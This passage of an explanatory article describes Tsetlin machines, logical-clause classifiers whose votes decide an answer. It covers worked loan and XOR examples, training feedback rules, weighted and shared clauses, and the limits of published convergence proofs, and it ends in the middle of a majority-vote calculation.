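# Tsetlin machines and other propositional logic learners as readable alternatives to neural networks

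## Readable models and the Tsetlin machine

A Tsetlin machine is a machine-learning classifier made of short logical rules. Each rule joins a few true/false statements with AND, for instance "stable income and no past default", and the rules that match a case vote for or against an answer. Neural networks classify cases by multiplying and adding very large sets of learned numbers, and people can't read the reasons for a decision from those numbers. This is harmless in many uses, but it matters when somebody has to be able to check the decision, as with a loan refusal or a medical diagnosis. Could a model made of logical rules replace the neural network in such cases, and how much capability would be lost?

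Under US credit law, a lender who turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring that these reasons reflect the real basis of the model's decision. A lender with an opaque model therefore needs a way to extract those reasons from it.

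### Explanations from inside the model and from outside it

The usual way to explain a model's answer is to apply a separate method afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Two such methods, LIME and SHAP, are common in finance, and neither needs access to the model's internals. LIME makes many random variations of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP divides the output among the input features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

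It is hard to know whether to believe the result. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk, points out that LIME's explanations change from run to run because of its random variations. Explanation methods also often disagree with each other, as *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found when it compared six of them on eight models and four datasets. In the paper's interviews, 84% of participants had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled way that practitioners resolved them.

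Tests for picking out the right explanation also conflict. Suppose an explanation names a few features as important. One test keeps only those features and checks that the model's score stays the same. Another deletes them and checks that the score falls. Now consider a model that approves anyone with a salary or savings, and an applicant who has both. The explanation "salary" passes the first test perfectly but fails the second, because the applicant still has savings after the salary is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests, and a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting in which people use the explanation.

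A model that is interpretable by construction does not need a separate explanation method that might itself be wrong, because its own working parts are meant to be the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that many real problems do not fit a short rule list or a sparse linear formula, and cites the view that doctors owe patients whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. On that view, a readable model should be used only if it is at least as accurate as the opaque alternatives.

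A model can also be interpretable by construction without using logical rules. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a neural language model that routes part of every prediction through a layer of human-readable concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models whose training took 2 to 16 times as much computation. Anyone arguing for logical learners therefore has to show that rules explain decisions better or with less computation, rather than assume that neural networks must stay opaque.

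### Literals, clauses and votes

Granmo (2018) set out the basic design in *The Tsetlin Machine*. The input is a list of features, each either true (1) or false (0). A literal is a feature or its negation, so the feature "past default" yields two literals, "past default" and "not past default". A clause is an AND of literals. It fires (outputs 1) when all its literals are true, and outputs 0 otherwise.

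Every clause has a polarity. Positive clauses vote for a class and negative clauses vote against it. The vote sum for an input X is

v(X) = (number of positive clauses that fire) − (number of negative clauses that fire),

and the machine's answer is yes if v(X) is zero or more. With several classes, each class has its own clauses and its own vote sum, and the highest sum wins.

Granmo began with a simpler design, in which the answer is yes if any clause fires. This is an OR of ANDs, and with enough clauses it can express any formula in propositional logic, the logic of AND, OR and NOT. But real data are noisy, and with an OR, one bad clause can make the answer wrong. Replacing the OR with a count lets other clauses outvote the bad one.

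A loan model small enough to work through by hand has three features: I (stable income), D (past default) and H (high debt). Its positive clauses, which favour approval, are "I and not D" and "not H". Its negative clauses are "D" and "H and not I".

An applicant with a stable income, no past default and high debt has I=1, D=0, H=1. Of the two clauses that vote for approval, "I and not D" fires because both of its literals are true, and "not H" does not fire because the debt is high. Of the two that vote against, "D" does not fire because there is no past default, and "H and not I" does not fire because the income is stable. The vote sum is 1 − 0 = +1, so the answer is to approve. The reason is the clause that fired, a stable income with no past default.

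Three features allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a table.

| I | D | H | Clauses that fire | Vote sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | for: I and not D; not H | +2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | for: I and not D | +1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | for: not H | +1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | for: not H; against: D | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | for: not H; against: D | 0 | approve |
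| 1 | 1 | 1 | against: D | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | against: H and not I | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | against: D; H and not I | −2 | refuse |

The table shows that two kinds of applicant with a past default get a loan only because a tie counts as a yes, which is not obvious from the four clauses. A bank might well dislike that, and it can see the problem and change the rule. People hope readable models will allow this kind of checking.

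The row with I=1, D=1, H=1 is harder to explain. Both the past default and the high debt are reasons for the refusal, but the only clause that fires is "D", so the refusal notice would naturally give only the default. With low debt, "not H" would also have fired, the vote would have tied, and the same applicant would have got the loan. Anyone who reads only the firing clauses will miss the effect of debt, even in a model with only four clauses.

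Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, describe a related difficulty in ordinary rule-based models. A person can work out a rigorous explanation by hand when no two rules with different answers can fire on the same case and no rule contains superfluous conditions. The widely used tools they tested learn rule sets that break at least one of these requirements. A Tsetlin machine, by design, allows rules with different answers to fire on the same case and settles the conflict by a vote. A person can therefore inspect the model's parts, but fully explaining a decision can still take some computation.

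A real Tsetlin machine learns its clauses through training. Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton for every literal. The automaton is a small counter that determines whether the clause includes that literal, and rewards and penalties move it up and down during training. The loan model would need six automata per clause, or 24 in all.

### Turning numbers, words and pixels into true/false features

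Booleanisation turns raw data into true/false features before learning starts. For a feature such as "high debt", somebody has chosen the amount at which debt becomes high, and a clause can use only the resulting true/false value.

The usual way to encode numbers is a thermometer code, in which each feature records whether a number reaches a given threshold. With age thresholds of 25, 35, 50 and 65, a 42-year-old becomes 1, 1, 0, 0. The ones fill up from the left like mercury, which preserves the order of the ages. Clauses can also negate features, so "at least 35 and not at least 50" picks out people from 35 to 49 with two literals. The clauses cannot express a boundary at 40, because no feature marks one.

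Abeyrathna, Granmo and colleagues (2019), in *A Scheme for Continuous Input to the Tsetlin Machine*, used every distinct value in the data as a threshold, with "at most" in place of "at least". A column that contains 3.834, 5.779 and 10.008 then gives three features, and 5.779 becomes 0, 1, 1. This loses nothing in the training data, but a column with a thousand distinct values adds two thousand literals to the choices for each clause. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (2020) instead recommends a chosen grid of thresholds, finer where the data are dense. Another option is a one-hot code, with one feature per range and exactly one of them true. *Spectral Haar Binarizer* (2026), a paper on classifying light spectra, notes that a thermometer code gives the clauses conditions of the form "above this threshold", while a one-hot code gives them "inside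 this range".

Words and pixels are simpler to encode. A text feature can record whether a word or a pair of words occurs in the document, and a pixel can count as true if it is brighter than some cutoff. Both encodings lose information, such as word order beyond the pair in text and shades of grey in images.

A coarse encoding may reduce accuracy, though it is hard to say how much without trying others. *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network* (2026) used a standard Tsetlin machine as a baseline to predict whether each of 48,842 people in census-style records earned more than $50,000. It split each number into four intervals, which together with the categories gave 126 features. The machine classified 77.2% of the test data correctly. Predicting that nobody earned more than $50,000 would score 76.1%, so the clauses had learned very little. The paper attributes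 the low accuracy on this task to the Tsetlin machine and does not explore other encodings.

Good feature names also help readers who know what the measurements mean. The software library *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026) can print a Tsetlin machine's rule with the condition "worst_perimeter>=105.9" in place of "x37".

### Origins and relatives

The Soviet mathematician Michael Tsetlin published on the automaton in 1961, long before the Tsetlin machine. The automaton learns which of two actions is rewarded more often, using only the reward or penalty that follows each try, and its whole memory is one integer. A single automaton does this well, but large teams did not, because each automaton's trial and error is noise to all the others. For decades, this limited the approach to small pattern-recognition problems.

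In 2018 Ole-Christoffer Granmo of the University of Agder in Norway proposed getting around the noise by arranging the automata in a game whose rewards and penalties steer each team towards a useful clause. Granmo named the method after Tsetlin, and has since co-written a large share of the papers on it and taken a role at Literal Labs, a startup working to commercialise it. Results from researchers unconnected to Granmo or the company therefore deserve some extra weight.

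Tsetlin machines have to compete with other learners that produce propositional logic, as well as with neural networks. One alternative is a rule list, a chain of if-then rules in which the first match decides. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The complete list predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three priors, and no for everybody else. The paper's algorithm, CORELS, certifies that no other list in the class it searches does better on the training data, by a measure that counts errors and penalizes length.

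A rule set is unordered and outputs yes if any of its rules matches, which is the OR of ANDs that Granmo started from. Its complexity is easy to state. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) adds up the lengths of the rules and caps the total.

Logic-gate networks are closer to neural networks. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) wired two-input gates together at random and used training to choose each gate's type from the 16 possible ones. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 types, so the gradient methods used for neural networks apply. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted type. The finished network can classify over a million small images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core. Every part of it is plain logic, but that does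 not make it readable, because a decision passes through many layers of gates and following one by eye looks hopeless in any sizeable network.

### Accuracy, readability and scale

The evidence has to settle three things about these learners, and good news on one of them says little about the other two.

Accuracy comes first, because a readable model that is often wrong is no use to a hospital or a bank. Granmo reported that the Tsetlin machine was competitive with neural networks and several other standard methods on five benchmarks. Those problems were small by present standards, and the method can also do badly, as it did on the income records. Judging it requires knowing how large the accuracy gap is on each kind of data, and whether the neural network in the comparison was strong or weak.

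A model made of rules can still be hard to read, so its readability needs separate evidence. In the *torchtsetlin* paper, a machine with 20 clauses recovered the hidden pattern in a toy problem with twelve features and 40% of the training labels wrong, and printed it as rules with two conditions each. The same library's model for film reviews has 20,000 clauses that draw on 10,000 literals. At ten seconds a clause, reading them all would take over 55 hours. Only the clauses that fire vote on a given review, but the others can matter too, as the loan example showed. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (2025) acknowledges that clauses which slide across an image as filters do not map directly onto the picture, and proposes a way of summarising them. Researchers should use actual readers to measure simulatability, which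 is whether people can work through such a model in reasonable time.

A Tsetlin machine's accuracy and readability both depend on its size. The film-review model needs 200 million automata, one for every pairing of a clause with a literal, just to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If harder tasks need many more clauses, the machine will take longer to train, use more memory and be harder to read. The case for replacing neural networks is strongest where a small machine is accurate enough, and how many important decisions meet that condition is an empirical question.

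## How a Tsetlin machine learns its clauses

The loan model's four clauses were given in advance. A real Tsetlin machine starts from random clauses and corrects them one training example at a time. Each correction only moves some counters up or down by one.

### Automata and their teams

A Tsetlin automaton has two actions and 2N states. In a Tsetlin machine, the automaton excludes its literal from the clause in states 1 to N and includes it in states N+1 to 2N. A reward moves the state one step away from the middle, which strengthens the current action. A penalty moves it one step towards the middle.

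If N is 100, an automaton in state 98 excludes its literal, and three penalties in a row move it to state 101, where it includes the literal. An automaton in state 150 needs 50 penalties in a row to switch back. Reversing a settled decision takes more penalties when N is larger, so a few mislabelled examples do little harm. Granmo added a third response, inaction, which leaves the state unchanged.

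The two automata for a feature and its negation can make the clause require the feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. If they include both literals, the clause contradicts itself and never fires, so one wrong automaton can disable an otherwise correct clause.

This dependence causes the noise that used to make large teams fail, since each automaton received only the reward that followed the actions of the whole team. Kleinrock and Tung studied the problem in 1996. More states per automaton would average out the noise, but the number required grows without limit, and learning becomes impractically slow. A designer also can't list a suitable reward for every situation, because a team of W automata has 2^W joint actions, and even a toy machine with 20 clauses over 12 features has 480 automata.

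Granmo's solution was to calculate each automaton's feedback from the correct answer for the example, whether the automaton's own clause fires, and whether its own literal is true. The clauses influence each other through a single number, the vote sum, which affects only how often a clause gets feedback. The 480 automata therefore play 20 nearly separate games with 24 players each. The feedback is still somewhat noisy because a clause's output depends on all 24 of its automata, and convergence proofs are needed to establish when such a game ends in the right clause.

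### One training step

Training repeats the same four steps for every example.

1. Evaluate every clause on the example. A clause with no literals outputs 1 during training and 0 in use, so an empty clause can start to learn but can't vote in the finished machine.
2. Add up the votes to get the vote sum v, and clip it to the range from −T to T, where T is the voting target.
3. Select clauses for feedback at random, each with the same probability.
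4. Move the counters of the selected clauses, following the rules for Type I or Type II feedback.

The selection probability and the type of feedback depend on the true class.

| | True class is 1 | True class is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of selecting each clause | (T − v)/2T | (T + v)/2T |
| Selected positive clauses receive | Type I | Type II |
| Selected negative clauses receive | Type II | Type I |

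With more than two classes, the machine gives the correct class the feedback in the first column and one randomly chosen wrong class the feedback in the second. The other classes get no feedback from that example.

Type I feedback goes to clauses that should fire. In the tables, "up" means one step towards including the literal, "down" means one step towards excluding it, and s is the specificity.

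| Type I feedback | Literal is true | Literal is false |
|---|---|---|
| Clause fires | up with probability (s − 1)/s | down with probability 1/s |
| Clause is silent | down with probability 1/s | down with probability 1/s |

A clause that fires gains more of the literals that are true in the example, so it describes that example in more detail. A clause that doesn't fire loses literals until it has few enough to fire. Granmo found that accuracy on some datasets improves if true literals in a firing clause always move toward inclusion, and most Tsetlin machine software offers this as an option.

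Type II feedback goes to clauses that ought to stay silent.

| Type II feedback | Literal is true | Literal is false |
|---|---|---|
| Clause fires | no change | up |
| Clause is silent | no change | no change |

When a clause wrongly fires on an example, Type II feedback pushes all the literals that are false in that example toward inclusion. The one nearest the boundary enters the clause first. That single false literal is enough to stop the clause from firing on the example, so the pushing ends. Some newer papers, including *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025), call the two parts of Type I feedback "recognize" and "erase" and call Type II "reject".

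Suppose T is 15, s is 3.9, the vote sum is 5 and the true class is 1. The prediction is already correct, but the vote sum is below the target of 15, so each clause gets feedback with probability (15 − 5)/30 = 1/3. In a selected positive clause that fires, each true literal goes up with probability 2.9/3.9 = 0.744 and each false literal goes down with probability 1/3.9 = 0.256. In a selected positive clause that does not fire, every literal goes down with probability 0.256. In a selected negative clause that fires, every false literal goes up.

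If the true class were 0, the same vote sum would give the wrong prediction, and the selection probability would be (15 + 5)/30 = 2/3. For an example of class 1, every clause receives feedback when the vote sum is −15, and none does when it is 15 or more. This cut-off keeps the clauses from all learning the same pattern, because only examples that are still short of votes continue to change them.

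### The noisy XOR problem

Granmo tested the procedure on a small artificial problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 examples has twelve random true/false features, numbered here from x0 to x11. The correct output is 1 if exactly one of x0 and x1 is true, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). The other ten features are irrelevant. Granmo flipped 40% of the outputs, trained the machine on half of the examples and tested it against the correct outputs.

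No single feature helps here, because x0 is true equally often in both classes. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a separate weight, scored 49.8%, no better than guessing. A Tsetlin machine with 20 clauses, T = 15 and s = 3.9 averaged 99.3% over 100 runs, and a neural network averaged 95.4%. Granmo printed the positive clauses "x0 and not x1" and "x1 and not x0", which together define XOR. The negative clauses were "x0 and x1" and "not x0 and not x1".

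Each automaton starts at random in state N or N+1, so a new clause includes about half of the 24 possible literals. There is a 97% chance that it includes some feature together with its negation, and such a clause can't fire. Type I feedback therefore pushes every automaton toward excluding its literal. The automata for included literals start at N+1, just over the boundary, so one push removes each of these literals.

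Suppose a positive clause has shrunk to "x0". When x1 is false, 60% of the training labels are 1, and Type I feedback raises the counter for "not x1" because that literal is true. When x1 is true, 60% of the labels are 0, and Type II feedback raises the same counter because the literal is false. If the machine selects clauses half of the time, the counter for "not x1" rises by an average of 0.086 steps per example, compared with 0.061 for an irrelevant literal such as x5 and 0.036 for x1. So "not x1" is the most likely literal to enter the clause next, but one of the twenty irrelevant literals may well enter before it.

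A different balance removes the literals that should not be there. All the literals in a firing clause are true, so Type I feedback pushes them up with probability (s − 1)/s when the clause fires, and down with probability 1/s when it is silent. Type II feedback never touches them. If the clause fires on a share p of the examples labelled 1, its literals stay in when

p(s − 1)/s > (1 − p)/s, or more simply p > 1/s.

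With s = 3.9, a clause has to fire on more than 25.6% of the examples labelled 1, including the wrongly labelled ones.

| Clause | Share of examples labelled 1 on which it fires | Outcome when 1/s = 0.256 |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.50 | keeps its literal and gains others |
| x0 and not x1 | 0.30 | keeps its literals |
| x0 and x5 | 0.25 | loses literals |
| x0 and x1 | 0.20 | loses literals |
| x0 and not x1 and x5 | 0.15 | loses literals |

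The correct clause survives, while the wrong pairs and the overlong clause lose their literals and start again. This calculation assumes that every example brings feedback equally often, which is only roughly true because the vote sum changes how likely feedback is. Still, it fits Granmo's tests of different values of s, in which accuracy rose with s up to a point and then slowly declined. Granmo chose 3.9 from that curve. By the calculation, an s of 3 would be too low to keep "x0 and not x1" together, and an s of 5 would let the wrong pair "x0 and x5" survive.

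The vote sum can't reach 15 in this experiment because at most 10 of the 20 clauses are positive. Feedback therefore never stops, and the finished clauses stay the same only because their counters are too far from the boundary for feedback to push them across it.

Thambawita and colleagues ran the same problem with six software libraries. Five finished at 100%, but the sixth, green-tsetlin, finished at 54.9%. It starts its automata in different states and shares one pool of clauses between the classes. It also normally returns to its best pass through the training data, which the comparison did not allow. The learning rule is evidently sensitive to such details even on a toy problem. This problem suits the method unusually well because two short AND-rules describe the answer exactly.

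### What T, s and the number of clauses do

The condition p > 1/s shows why a larger s gives longer clauses. Each extra literal reduces the share of examples on which a clause fires, and a larger s lowers the share required. *A Tsetlin Machine with Multigranular Clauses* (Gorji, Granmo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of s set too high. A pattern with two literals covers a quarter of the examples, but s is 16. The clause can then add two needless literals, each of which halves its coverage, from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16. The machine needs four such clauses, one for each combination of the extra features, to cover what one clause could have covered.

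Some problems need a high s. Gorji and colleagues also built a task in which half of the examples depend on whether an odd number of five features are true. To express this, an AND-rule has to fix the values of all five features and of a sixth that marks whether the odd-number rule applies. This takes 16 clauses per class, each of which fires on 1/32 of the examples of its class. By the same condition, s has to be above 32, and the best values in their search were between 35 and 110. The number of clauses mattered just as much. Accuracy was 78.2% with 10 clauses, which can't cover all the combinations, but rose to 95.9% with 100 and 98.0% with 500.

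The standard machine uses one value of s for all its clauses, although real data mix common and rare patterns. Gorji and colleagues gave each clause its own s, spread evenly from 2 to 200, and got about the same accuracy on this task without searching for the best value.

T also affects clause length, though less directly, because a higher T makes the machine select clauses more often and the extra feedback brings in more literals. In *Inference Latency-Aware Tsetlin Machine Training*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with 300 clauses per class. The total number of included literals generally rose with both T and s. Accuracy was best in a band of settings where a higher T was paired with a lower s. Above the band, the clauses had too many literals and fitted the training images too closely, and below it they had too few to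 tell the digits apart. Raising s also reduced the number of clauses that fired on each image, while raising T increased it somewhat.

More clauses let the machine store more patterns but do not always improve its accuracy. *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability* (Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin, 2020) reports results for 2 to 8,000 clauses on several small datasets. On the records of 250 companies, a standard machine predicted bankruptcy with 80.7% accuracy using 2 clauses and 99.8% using 100. Increasing the number to 8,000 did not improve accuracy further, but it raised the number of literals in the model from 222 to 15,201. On a dataset of 576 examples about which way a balance scale tips, accuracy fell from 94.8% with 100 clauses to 78.0% with 8,000.

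These results weaken Granmo's early claim that the method has a built-in resistance to overfitting, since it evidently overfits with a few hundred examples and thousands of clauses. Granmo inferred this resistance from MNIST, where test accuracy kept rising even as training accuracy approached 99.9%.

The average clause on the balance-scale data had seven or eight literals whether the machine had 100 clauses or 8,000, so the model grew by adding clauses rather than lengthening them. But Abeyrathna, Abouzeid and colleagues (2023), in *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size*, report that large pools of clauses tend to produce long ones, and they add a soft limit on length. In the version that Thambawita and colleagues describe, a firing clause that exceeds the limit gets the Type I feedback meant for a silent clause, so it drops literals. Accuracy falls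 only gradually as the limit tightens, even as the clauses approach a single literal.

### Weighted clauses and shared clauses

A standard machine can give a pattern more influence only by learning the same clause several times. On the bankruptcy data, a standard machine with ten clauses, five of them negative, learned the same negative clause five times. That clause fires when a company's competitiveness is poor.

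A weight does the job of the copies. The vote sum becomes

v(X) = (total weight of the positive clauses that fire) − (total weight of the negative clauses that fire).

In *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine*, Phoulady, Granmo and colleagues (2019) start every clause's weight at 1. When a clause fires, they multiply its weight by 1 + γ if it gets Type I feedback and divide it by the same amount if it gets Type II, where γ is a small learning rate. Clauses that are usually right therefore come to count for more than clauses that often fire wrongly. The weighted machine matched the standard one with a quarter of the clauses on MNIST, about a third on film reviews and a fiftieth on positions from the board game Connect-4. The weights learned from MNIST ranged from 0.09 to 21.01, so the heaviest clause counted for as much as 233 copies of the lightest.

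Fractional weights are awkward to read. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin use whole numbers instead, adding 1 where Phoulady and colleagues multiply and subtracting 1 where they divide. A weight of 3 counts as three copies of the clause, and a weight of 0 switches it off. On the bankruptcy data, the machine with whole-number weights reached its best score with 379 literals, while the standard machine needed 3,622. The machine with fractional weights needed 3,478, so weighting alone does not guarantee a smaller model.

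In a standard Tsetlin machine, each class has its own clauses, so two classes that need the same pattern must both learn it. The coalesced Tsetlin machine, described by Glimsdal and Granmo (2021) in *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing*, puts all the clauses in one pool and gives each clause a separate weight for every class. A clause votes for a class if its weight for that class is positive and against it if the weight is negative. In their example, a machine with two features has three outputs, XOR, AND and OR, and the clause "x1 and not x2" votes for XOR and OR and against AND.

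Training still uses the same two types of feedback. The sign of a clause's weight for a class determines whether the clause counts as positive or negative for that class. When the clause fires, Type I feedback moves the weight one step away from zero, and Type II feedback moves it one step towards zero. One example can bring feedback from several classes to the same clause, and this feedback may conflict over which literals the clause should include.

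Sharing helps most when clauses are scarce. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, with clauses that scan patches of the image, 50 clauses per class gave 72.0% accuracy without sharing and 89.7% with it. With 8,000 per class, accuracy was 96.1% without sharing and 96.3% with it. Sharing also helped when one class had few examples. After Glimsdal and Granmo removed 90% of the favourable film reviews from the training data, test accuracy fell by 30.5 percentage points for the standard machine and by 2.8 for the coalesced one. However, a shared clause no longer belongs to one class, so a reader has to look at ten weights to see what it does in a machine that recognises ten digits.

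### Comparison with gradient descent

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The designer picks a loss function, which measures how bad the network's output is, and the training software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss. Gradient descent does not work directly on a clause because the clause's output jumps between 0 and 1, so a tiny change usually has no effect and there is no slope to follow. The logic-gate networks described earlier avoid this problem by training softened gates and making them strict afterwards.

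A Tsetlin machine keeps its clauses strictly true or false throughout learning and uses no gradients. It still responds to error through (T − v)/2T, which is the gap between the vote sum v and its target T, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This gap sets the probability of a change, but every change is one step, whereas gradient descent varies the size of the change. Gradient descent also calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, while a Tsetlin machine selects every clause with the same probability, regardless of how much that clause affects the answer.

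Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, tested a Tsetlin machine with a loss function. For each clause, they calculate how much the loss would change if the clause's output were flipped, and they give feedback more often to clauses that affect the loss more. They use the gradient to update the clause weights, as in a neural network. The method keeps the automata and the AND-rules as they were but no longer needs T.

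The clearest gain was in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. With the loss function most common in classification, calibration error fell by a factor of 3 to 11 across six datasets. Better calibration would help a hospital that wants to send uncertain cases to a doctor, for example, because the vote sum of a standard machine is a poor measure of uncertainty.

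The accuracy results are less convincing. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 85.5% to 88.6%, but Phoulady and colleagues had already reached 90.3% on the same reviews using the ordinary rule with more clauses and different words as features. The ordinary rule could therefore probably have scored higher in the newer comparison, and Shende and colleagues did not search extensively for good settings for either method. On MNIST, the ordinary rule was slightly more accurate, at 98.75% against 98.55%.

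## What has been proved about learning and explaining with clauses

In the original paper, Granmo claimed that a Tsetlin machine learns "without local optima, only global ones". A local optimum is a state that no small change improves, although a better state exists elsewhere. Gradient descent can end up in one, so a learner that never does would have an advantage over neural networks. The proofs published since then cover much less than he claimed.

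### The equilibrium argument

Granmo treats each clause as a game between its automata. The first theorem is that if some OR of clauses gives the best possible answers and fewer than half of the labels are wrong, every clause in that OR is a Nash equilibrium. This means that no automaton would gain by changing its own choice alone. The second theorem is that no other clause is an equilibrium, so a clause that stops changing would have to be a correct one.

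The choice of s partly determines which clauses count as correct. Each pattern must cover more than 1/s of the examples, and adding any other literal must reduce its coverage below 1/s. A single value of s can't suit both common and rare patterns. In the example from Gorji and colleagues, s was 16 and the pattern covered a quarter of the examples, so the clauses kept two unnecessary literals.

The theorems also consider one clause at a time. In the XOR problem, "x0 and not x1" is an equilibrium for every positive clause. If they all learned it, each clause would be correct by itself, but the machine would miss the other half of the pattern. This outcome looks very much like a local optimum of the whole machine, and Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2020) acknowledge the risk in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators*. The voting target T is supposed to prevent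 it, but Granmo's two theorems do not cover T, and the paper offers only "a sketch for a proof" of convergence itself.

### Convergence theorems for small formulas

A full proof has to show that the counters reach an absorbing state, which is one they never leave. Zhang and colleagues started with the smallest case, which has one feature x, one clause and two automata. If the label always equals x, the clause ends up as "x" however few states the automata have, as long as some examples have the label 1. The same result holds for "not x" when the labels are inverted.

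Wrong labels add two conditions. The number of states per automaton must grow without limit, and s must lie in a certain range. If x is true half of the time and a share e of the labels is wrong, the range is

1/(1 − e) < s < 1/e.

With 10% wrong labels, s can be between 1.11 and 10, but with 40% it must be between 1.67 and 2.5. There is an upper limit because each wrong 0 label makes Type II feedback push "not x" into the clause, and Type I feedback pushes it out at a rate proportional to 1/s, which is too slow if s is large. The same balance gives an upper limit of 5 for the clause "x0 and not x1" in the noisy XOR problem, where the clause fires on fewer wrongly labelled examples. Granmo's choice of 3.9 is below that limit.

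In *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first studied two clauses whose eight automata have two states each. The machine has 2^8 = 256 possible states, so they could calculate where training leads from each one. With s = 10 and T = 1, training always ends with one clause for each half of XOR. The same calculation for the 480 automata of the noisy XOR machine would involve at least 2^480 states, or about 3 × 10^144.

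Their second theorem covers any number of clauses and shows why T is needed. Without T, a clause never settles, because it keeps getting feedback from both halves of XOR and no single clause can match both. When T is used, examples from one half stop producing feedback once T clauses fire on them, and the remaining clauses then learn from the other half. Both halves need T clauses, so T can be at most half the number of clauses.

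The AND and OR proofs first appeared in *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* (2021). One clause is enough for AND. OR is true for three combinations of inputs, but T can be as high as half the number of clauses. The clause "x0" fires whether or not x1 is true, so T copies of "x0" and T copies of "x1" cover all three combinations.

Zhang, Jiao and Granmo (2026) give the most complete treatment in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*. They extend the results from two features to any number and find that the machine still converges when some features are irrelevant. When some labels are wrong, it can still learn efficiently but does not converge exactly. This lack of exact convergence fits the one-bit result, since enough wrong labels in a row can move any counter with a finite number of states back across the boundary.

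Belaid, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines*, handled longer clauses by changing the machine so that feedback to a literal does not depend on whether the clause fires. Each automaton therefore learns independently. They prove that a single clause converges to any AND of literals if p, a setting that controls how strongly feedback favours including literals, is between 0.5 and 1.

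The effect can be extremely weak, though. If the target has k literals and all inputs are equally common, each correct literal moves towards inclusion with probability

0.5 + 2^(1−k) × (p − 0.5).

With ten literals and p = 0.75, this is 0.5005, so the counter gains about one step per thousand examples. An automaton with 100 states per action would include the literal only about 55% of the time, however long training lasted. Exact convergence therefore needs both unlimited states and unlimited time here too.

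| Formula to learn | Machine in the proof | Labels | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, or not x | one clause | correct | some examples have label 1 |
| x, or not x | one clause | some wrong | unlimited states, s within a range |
| XOR of two features | any number of positive clauses | correct | T at most half the number of clauses |
| AND of two features | one clause | correct | feedback never stops |
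| OR of two features | any number of positive clauses | correct | T at most half the number of clauses |
| AND of any length | one clause, simplified feedback | correct | p between 0.5 and 1 |

All of these theorems assume unlimited training time, and none gives the number of examples needed for a given accuracy. The proofs for two features also leave out negative clauses. The OR proof assumes that the machine outputs yes when at least T clauses fire, but in practice it does so when the votes for a class at least equal the votes against it.

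The theorems do not cover even Granmo's noisy XOR experiment, which had wrong labels, negative clauses and T = 15 with only ten positive clauses. With that many positive clauses, the XOR theorem would allow a T of at most 5. Thambawita and colleagues recover the rule with the same settings, but they monitor training on correctly labelled test data, which somebody with noisy real data would not have. The film-review model, with 20,000 clauses, is even further from anything in the table, so the evidence for large machines is experimental.

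### Rule sets and votes

A trained machine's clauses look like a list of rules, but a clause that fires now only adds or removes a vote. In Granmo's first design, each clause was a complete rule that could settle the answer alone.

A vote can reproduce any rule set with only two extra clauses. The rules become the positive clauses, and the negative clauses are "x" and "not x" for some feature x. Exactly one negative clause always fires, so the vote sum is the number of matching rules minus one. This sum is zero or more exactly when at least one rule matches.

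Going the other way can be enormously expensive. Take 21 features, with a positive clause "x_i" and a negative clause "not x_i" for each feature. If k features are true, k positive clauses and 21 − k negative clauses fire, so

v = k − (21 − k) = 2k − 21.

The answer is yes when k is at least 11. These 42 single-literal clauses therefore compute a majority vote among the features.

Written as an OR of ANDs, the same function needs a separate term for every set of 11 features. To see why, take an input in which exactly 11 features are true. Some term must fire on it, and that term can't require any of the ten false features to be true. If the term also left out one of the 11 true features, it would still fire with only ten features true, where the answer should be no. So the term must name all 11, and it can't serve any other set. There are

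21! / (11! × 10!) = 352,716

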